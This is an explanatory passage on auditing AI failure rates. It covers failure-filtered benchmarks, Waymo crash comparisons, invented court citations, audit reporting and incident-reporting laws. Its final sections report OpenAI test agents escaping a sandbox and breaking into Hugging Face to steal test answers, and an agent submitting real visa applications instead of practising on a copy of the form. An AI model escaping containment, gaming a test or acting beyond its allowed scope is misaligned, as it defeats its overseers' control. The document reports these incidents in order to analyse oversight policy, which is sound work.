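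Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions had errors such as ambiguous wording or more than one correct answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions by correcting wrong labels, removing duplicates and rebalancing the topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score in September 2025, at 55.6. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The cleaner answer key makes this score more trustworthy, but the questions still come from a set filtered for failure.

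*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the strictest filter, because a single correct answer from a model could rule a question out. It collected difficult questions from experts around the world and rejected those that leading models could answer. Reviewers then checked the rest. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would pass the filter about 3% of the time.

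Phan and colleagues reported low accuracy for every leading model at launch, and calibration errors above 70%. They measured root-mean-square error, which is the square root of a quantity like the reliability term, so the critic's collection of 436 answers would have an error of about 40%. The filter contributed to both results. The models that screened the questions had just failed all of them, so on those first attempts any confidence above zero counted as overconfidence. The launch figures show that the models seldom signalled that they couldn't answer these questions, but not how overconfident they would be on expert questions in general, including the ones they could answer.

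A high score from a later model is easier to interpret because the filter can't produce one. Phan and colleagues suggest such a score would indicate expert-level ability on academic questions with definite answers, though not in open-ended research.

To build Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary errors. They used these and other sources to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers wrote several variants of each question, which had to pass a similar filter, and ended up with 136 families of four questions.

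The five best models could still score 96% to 98% on a single try because the filter was mild and most of the 18 models tested were newer than the ones that screened the questions. Even if all five screening models had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still have had an 18% chance of passing the filter.

Four people also answered the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That figure also comes from selected questions, because Kelly and colleagues had removed every family whose original question fewer than three of the four people solved, along with families that failed a quality check. Before those removals, 80.3% of the answers were right. The four people answered each question once and never saw the variants, so their 90.8% can't be compared with the top models' 85.8%, which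 counts a family only if all 16 tries succeeded.

Kelly and colleagues say the test measures reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not on a uniform sample of everyday queries. The top models' error rate of 2% to 4% is therefore not their failure rate on easy tasks in general, which is probably lower.

### What tests of this kind are good for

Failure-filtered tests are good for finding weaknesses. In Humanity's First Exam, about 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position. Extra reasoning hardly helped with visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for getting all 16 tries right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A developer can act on these results without knowing how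 often users ask a model to count objects, and an auditor can use them to decide which kinds of use to sample more heavily.

These tests can also distinguish between good models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries had to succeed. But a filter can be unfair to the models whose failures were used to build the test. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test made only of the first model's mistakes, the first would score zero if it repeated its answers, and the second would score 90%.

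Humanity's First Exam largely avoids this problem because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions. Filtering questions with older models still selects for weaknesses that newer models share. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

Repeating a filtered test on successive models can show progress on the same questions. If the score rises from 40% to 60% from one model to the next, the newer model is better at the kind of question earlier models got wrong, provided the answers haven't leaked into its training data. The gain on ordinary questions may be much smaller, because earlier models may already have answered most of those correctly.

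Authors could make their tests more useful by keeping the questions that models answered correctly. If SimpleQA's writers had saved every question they discarded, an auditor could add a random sample of these to the test, weight each question according to its chance of selection, and estimate accuracy and calibration for all the questions they wrote. The estimate still wouldn't describe real use, because people who write test questions ask different things from people who want to know the answers.

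## Comparing a system with people and with other systems

The shop's chatbot misstates the refund rules in 2% of conversations. Whether that is good enough depends on what would replace it. If the shop's staff misstate the rules in 5% of conversations, the chatbot is an improvement. If they do so in 0.5%, the chatbot makes four times as many mistakes.

A fair comparison needs the same definition of failure on both sides, the same mix of tasks and the same chance that someone notices a failure. The shop might count every inaccurate sentence from the chatbot but count staff mistakes only when they lead to a lost refund. It might also send simple questions to the chatbot and difficult ones to staff. It keeps a log of every chat, while most phone calls leave no record. If staff are wrong 5% of the time but the manager hears about only one mistake in ten, their failure rate will look like 0.5%,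 and the shop may drop the more accurate option.

Test conditions have to match too, as they didn't for the people and models that took Humanity's First Exam.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars offer the fullest public comparison between an AI system and people, because governments record human crashes and estimate how far people drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers:

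| Crashes involving | Waymo vehicles, approximate number | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The numbers in the second column follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The gap in injury crashes has been stable over time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found a reduction of 80% over the first 7.1 million miles. But the gap varies by type of crash. In the latest data, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

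Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They excluded freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The unit being counted must also match. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each crash that one of its own cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to have a crash rate almost 80% higher than theirs.

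### Crashes that nobody reports to the police

Until June 2025, US rules required driverless-car companies to report even minor contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo cites an estimate by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Recorded crashes are then 68% of the total, so the correction divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Reversing it shows how much it contributes to the result for injury crashes:

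| | Waymo rate | Benchmark, corrected | Reduction | Benchmark, uncorrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 2.56 | 74% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 4.56 | 85% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.69 | 49% |

The correction adds eight percentage points overall and 16 in Los Angeles, where the gap is smaller. It is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. But even without the correction, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes, and the airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use it.

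Comparisons of minor crashes are much less reliable. Waymo's page gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, handled the problem from the other side. Instead of adding unreported human crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed driverless-car crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, which covered about 50 million miles in that period, the choice of definition decides who looks safer:

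| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that met the study's other criteria | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would, or might, report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues published the figure in the middle row. The top row is the least fair of the three comparisons because it includes every robotaxi crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to police.

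The middle row depends on judgement. To check their count, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement, and concluded that the count was probably too high, if anything. Their percentages don't clearly support that, because they imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, compared with the 159 that the researchers judged reportable or possibly reportable. Police may, however, attend a crash without filing a report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test, and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its crash rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

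### What critics say about the comparison

The data come from the company, but federal rules require the crash reports, and NHTSA can investigate omissions. Outsiders can also download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, however, and the IIHS study had to rely on that figure. Even so, the 68% difference would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. A subtler problem is that the companies word the crash reports themselves. According to the recorded points of contact, the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model recognised only seven of them.

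The choice of benchmark matters more than the correction for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or 4.56 without the correction, while the benchmark from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is 1.27. The benchmarks cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below theirs, but the 47% figure is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that police might never record. When Teoh and colleagues applied their reporting test to both Waymo's crashes and the benchmark's, Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower.

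Their result for all reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35% lower, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting might explain it. The police data fit that explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix. This suggests that San Francisco's records leave out more of the minor crashes.

Other critics think the average driver is too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does cite a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars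 from model years 2018 to 2021. The newer-car benchmark is stricter and hardly changes the result, but it still includes drunk drivers.

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the IIHS study had too little data, comparing Waymo's 64 crashes with more than 24 million police-reported crashes nationwide. But the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the 64 Waymo crashes and hardly at all on the size of the human total. The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

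The objection is right about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of none, so Waymo's zero in the study period proves little. Even over 271 million miles, they would average only about six, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The estimate of 95% fewer serious injuries is also less precise than it sounds. It is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark, and the actual reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

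Empty cars complicate the injury figures. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found injuries in 28% of a set of driverless-car crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as injury crashes. This supports the claim that Waymo crashes less, but doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

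### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It listed just over 500 decisions worldwide in November 2025 and has grown since. An invented case gets into the database only if it is still in the document when it is filed, an opponent or judge looks it up, the court mentions it in a decision, and someone finds that decision.

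An auditor can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many filings AI helped to write, and that number is unknown. US federal district courts alone receive more than 300,000 civil cases a year, and each case can produce dozens of documents. In the American Bar Association's survey for 2024, 30% of lawyers reported that their offices used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. The survey doesn't measure the number of AI-assisted filings, and it leaves out people without lawyers, who account for many of the database's entries. If there had been a million AI-assisted filings by November 2025, 500 decisions would mean that at least one in 2,000 caused trouble. With ten million, the minimum would be one in 20,000.

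The database also lacks a human baseline. Lawyers misquoted judgments and cited overruled cases long before ChatGPT, but the database covers only errors connected with AI, so it can't show whether citations as a whole have become less accurate. Wholly invented cases are the clearest sign of AI's influence, because a lawyer copying from a legal database has little reason to make one up. AI could still reduce more ordinary mistakes.

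| Statement | Does the database support it? |
|---|---|
| AI has put invented cases into real court filings | Yes |
| By November 2025, courts had issued at least 500 decisions dealing with such material | Yes, if the entries are correct |
| Courts are dealing with more of these cases than before | Yes, though better detection may explain part of the rise |
| A growing share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases | No, because the number of such filings is unknown |
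| Lawyers who use AI make more citation errors than those who don't | No, because it has no error rate for either group |

An auditor could test the last two statements by taking random samples of filings from before and after chatbots became common and having the same people check every citation in both sets. To compare people who used AI with people who didn't, the auditor would also need to know which filings were written with AI.

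### Ranking vendors

Ranking companies by incident counts can mislead because the counts don't account for how many people use each company's systems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that in May 2024 the AI Incident Database listed Facebook as the deployer in 36 incidents and OpenAI in 20. At the time, Facebook had roughly 3 billion monthly users, and ChatGPT had about 190 million weekly users, estimated from published figures from before and after that date.

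- Facebook: 36 ÷ 3 billion = 12 incidents per billion users
- OpenAI: 20 ÷ 0.19 billion = about 105 incidents per billion users

Facebook has almost twice as many incidents as OpenAI, but OpenAI has about nine times as many per user. Neither ranking shows whose AI fails more often. The per-user comparison mixes weekly users with monthly users, and someone who scrolls past a recommended post uses AI differently from someone who asks for medical advice. Facebook's incidents also accumulated over many more years.

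Differences in visibility could reverse the order again. Suppose that, because journalists were watching chatbots closely, one in 100 of OpenAI's failures reached the database but only one in 1,000 of Facebook's did. The true rates would then be 10,500 failures per billion users for OpenAI and 12,000 for Facebook.

The same thing happens with cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most US crash reports about driver-assistance systems, which reflects the size of its fleet more than its risk per mile. In the IIHS study, 89 of the reportable or possibly reportable crashes involved Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox. Waymo's higher count doesn't mean its cars crash more often. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other two didn't publish enough mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)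 says it is impossible to know how commonly the other companies' vehicles crash. Santoro's exception for self-driving vehicles therefore applies fully only to Waymo.

Jang found a partial way to estimate risk without mileage data. When one car runs into the back of another, one driver strikes and the other is struck, so the two counts are equal across all human drivers. If how often a car is struck depends mainly on how much it drives, the ratio of strikes to times struck gives a rough measure of risk. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, the ratio was 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times struck. Leaving out the largest operator gave 0.14, but with so few crashes the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

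A car that brakes abruptly would be struck more often and so look better on this measure. The IIHS study shows little sign of this for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

### A difference in rates and the effect of the AI

Two correct failure rates can still give the wrong answer about which option is better. Suppose the shop sends most simple questions to its chatbot and most complicated ones to staff:

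| | Simple questions | Complicated questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18 wrong of 900 (2%) | 20 wrong of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Staff | 2 wrong of 200 (1%) | 120 wrong of 800 (15%) | 122 of 1,000 (12.2%) |

Overall, the chatbot fails less than a third as often as staff, but staff fail less often on each kind of question. If each had answered all 2,000 questions at its current failure rate for each kind, the chatbot would have got 202 wrong and staff 146. Moving more questions to the chatbot would therefore increase errors.

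*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines a comparison in which cars with a higher level of automation supposedly crashed 43% less often than those with a lower level. But the two groups did different amounts of freeway driving, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 10%.

Matching cases this way corrects only for differences that someone has recorded. If angry customers insist on speaking to a person, and anger makes a conversation harder, sorting questions into simple and complicated won't be enough. The shop could instead assign incoming questions to the chatbot or to staff at random. With enough questions, both would get a similar mix, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The shop should count customers who later switch in the group they were first assigned to, or the staff's results will again include more of the difficult cases.

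Waymo's comparison matches location and road type but isn't randomised. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for speed limits or time of day. Such differences probably don't explain the whole gap in crash rates, which is large, but they make 82% or 68% an uncertain estimate of what would happen if a driverless car took over a given journey. A ride-hailing service with both driverless and human-driven cars could produce a better estimate by assigning them to similar trips at random.

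The effect on a whole city also depends on which journeys the cars replace. If every robotaxi trip replaced a walk or a train ride, injury crashes would rise from the first mile, however safe the cars were. At injury crash rates of 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, total injury crashes stay the same when the service replaces one mile of human driving for every 5.6 miles its own cars drive, including empty miles. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but that doesn't follow from these rates.

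## Reporting an audit and checking a published figure

Outsiders can test Waymo's claims because the company publishes its crash counts, mileage and benchmark. Few companies publish as much about their AI systems, so readers often can't tell what a failure rate measures or whether it is right.

### What an audit report has to state

A good audit report gives readers enough detail to repeat the calculation and to see which choices would change the result. For an audit of the shop's refund chatbot, it might state the following:

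| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Failure | A reply that contradicts the shop's written refund rules |
| Unit of use | One conversation |
| Population and dates | Conversations in September 2026 in which a customer asked about a refund |
| Sampling frame | The shop's chat log, with 10,000 such conversations |
| Selection | A simple random sample of 600, so each conversation had a 6% chance |
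| Grader | Two people read all 600, and a third checked every flag against the rules; in a trial, the two readers caught 97 of 100 planted errors |
| Result | 12 failures, or 2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Exclusions | 240 conversations that the customer left before the chatbot replied; none of the 600 |
| Who chose the cases | An outside auditor, paid by the shop |

Correcting for the errors the readers miss would raise the rate only slightly, to 2.1%. Exclusions can matter much more. If the readers had set aside 60 of the 600 conversations as unclear and found 12 failures in the other 540, the shop could report 2.2%. But the rate for all 600 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 60 were failures, to 12%, if all of them were.

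Most of these details fit into one sentence:

> In September 2026, the chatbot misstated the shop's written rules in an estimated 2.0% of 10,000 refund conversations (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 3.5%), based on 12 failures in a random sample of 600 that an outside auditor drew and two people graded.

A press release might instead put it like this:

> An independent audit of 600 customer conversations found that our chatbot is 98% accurate on refunds.

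Both sentences could describe the same audit, but nobody can check the second. The 600 conversations might be a random sample or the 600 shortest. "Accurate" might mean that the chatbot stated the rules correctly, or only that no customer complained.

### Warning signs

The signs below are reasons to ask a question, not proof that someone is being dishonest.

| Warning sign | Usually from | Likely cause | Question to ask |
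|---|---|---|---|
| A screenshot without the number of tries | Critics | Someone kept the one answer that failed | How many times did you ask, and what were the other answers? |
| A rising count presented as a trend | Critics | More use or more reporting | How did exposure and reporting change? |
| A ranking of companies by incidents | Critics | Some have more users or disclose more | How many failures were there per use? |
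| High confidence in a set of wrong answers | Critics | Someone selected the answers by outcome | How often was the system right at that confidence level? |
| A tiny failure rate | Developers | A narrow definition, as in Google's one in 7 million | Which errors would not count as failures? |
| A rate per output or per step | Developers | A small unit makes the rate look low | What is the rate per task, conversation or user? |
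| "A representative sample", with no method | Developers | The frame leaves out difficult uses, or staff picked the cases | What list did you sample from, and who drew the sample? |
| "65% fewer failures", with no baseline | Developers | The remaining rate is unflattering, or the original rate was already tiny | What were the rates before and after? |
| No failures found | Developers | A small sample or a weak grader | How many cases did you check, and how many known failures did the grader catch? |
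| An unusual start or end date | Either | Someone chose the period after seeing the results | What is the rate for the months before and after? |

### Fixing the plan and drawing the sample

People who see the results before settling on a definition, a unit or a period can choose the version that suits them, and they can also choose between samples. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is 2% and someone draws five separate random samples of 600 conversations each. A developer who publishes only the best sample will typically report about eight failures, or 1.3%, while a critic who publishes only the worst will typically report about 16, or 2.7%.

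An auditor can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before anyone looks at the outcomes. The plan should include everything in the first table except the result, along with the number of samples the auditor will draw. If the plan has to change later, the auditor should explain why in the report and, where possible, also give the result under the original plan. OpenAI's researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, so readers can see the poor forecasts as well as the good ones.

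Letting an outsider draw the sample stops either side from picking convenient cases. The order of the steps matters:

1. The provider fixes the list of cases and publishes its length and a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list.
2. The outsider chooses a random number.
3. Software uses that number to select the cases, so anyone with the list can repeat the selection.

A provider that knew the random number in advance could arrange the list so that the software selected favourable conversations. The random draw also limits critics, who can't add a spectacular failure that it missed and have to accept a low failure rate if the sample produces one.

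Neither precaution can fix a poor plan. Publishing a narrow definition in advance doesn't make it broader, and a random sample from an incomplete log still misses whatever isn't in the log. But publishing the plan early lets the other side object before anyone knows whom the result will favour.

### What companies must report by law

Most of the new legal duties concern incidents, so they provide numerators for a failure rate. Two of them might also help with denominators:

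| Law | In effect | Main duty | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Numerator |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | In practice, from the same dates | Monitor high-risk systems after release | Possibly a denominator |
| California, SB 53 | 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Numerator |
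| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Numerator |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Report critical safety incidents and hire an independent auditor every year | Numerator, and perhaps a check on a denominator |

The EU's AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, but both depend on the high-risk classification, so they will probably have little effect until those dates. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

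Even then, the incident reports may not help outsiders much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that EU authorities have no duty to combine the reports or make them public. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 by July 2026.

Article 72 is a more promising source of denominators because it requires companies to collect data on how their systems perform in use. The Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included the number of uses as well as the number of failures, regulators could calculate failure rates.

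The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives an incident report four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these shows how much people used the model. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders probably won't be able to calculate one company's rate of incidents per use.

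New York requires the same four details, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state is also setting up an office with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power might allow the office to ask for more details.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. In these compliance audits, auditors must assess whether the company substantially complied with the law and evaluate its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report. An auditor could find that a developer followed all its procedures and never measure how often its models fail. But if the developer relies on a failure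 rate to show that its safeguards work, the auditor would have good reason to check how the developer calculated it.

### The attack that California's law didn't cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

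In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why reporting the attack might not be mandatory. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met parts of this definition but doubt that it met all of it. They also object that a company may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it meets the definition, although reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

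A spokesperson for the state agency that receives the reports told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A high reporting threshold saves companies and officials a lot of paperwork. But even this attack would be missing from the reported incidents, so counting them would show very little about how often AI agents escape control.

Zaheed Kara also criticises the EU's rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, but the rules didn't require an independent investigation or make the company share its lessons with other developers. Kara notes that the public learned about recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers, hacked companies and voluntary disclosures by AI firms.

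The brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must keep. It suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

These changes would let more failures through the filters on reports, so anyone comparing the years before and after them would have to count only the kinds of incident covered in both periods.

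Definitions also differ between governments. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit this definition, so it could appear in a federal count but not in California's.

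The unit being counted can also be unclear. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real website. A regulator could reasonably count this as one incident or 20.

### Access to usage logs

An outsider can't fully verify a failure rate without some access to the provider's logs, and companies largely decide who gets it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. In an audit, limits like these would determine the sampling frame, so the report should state them.

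Companies have good reasons to be cautious about disclosure. Logs can reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could also help someone sue the company. But when access is voluntary, Arnold and Llerena note, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which gives every company a reason to hold back. Requiring all companies to provide access would reduce this disadvantage.

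Users' privacy is a harder problem, since users may have told a chatbot things they would never tell an auditor. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep records of agents' activity and give them to investigators on request. The records could include a user's prompts and the agent's browsing history, and the researchers acknowledge that investigators' needs must be balanced against privacy. Keeping such records longer also means more can leak.

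An audit of a failure rate can be less intrusive than an investigation, because an investigator may need the complete record of one incident, including details that identify the people involved, while an auditor may need only a few thousand random conversations with those details removed. The audit also takes a modest amount of time, since reading 3,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

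The auditor can also test whether a log is complete without reading any users' conversations. The auditor could hold 30 conversations with the chatbot through ordinary accounts and later look for them in the provider's list. If a random 10% of conversations were missing, the auditor would have only a 4% chance of finding all 30. This works only if the provider can't recognise the test conversations and the test conversations resemble the ones most likely to be missing.

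In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to publish an embarrassing rate. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting, and audits need them just as much.

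A regulator with its own power to inspect doesn't need to be hired. The EU's July amendment allows officials from its AI Office to examine a company's records and take copies. This power covers AI systems built into very large search engines, so it probably covers Google's AI Overviews. But the office can use it only to enforce the AI Act, and an overview that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening is unlikely to break that law.
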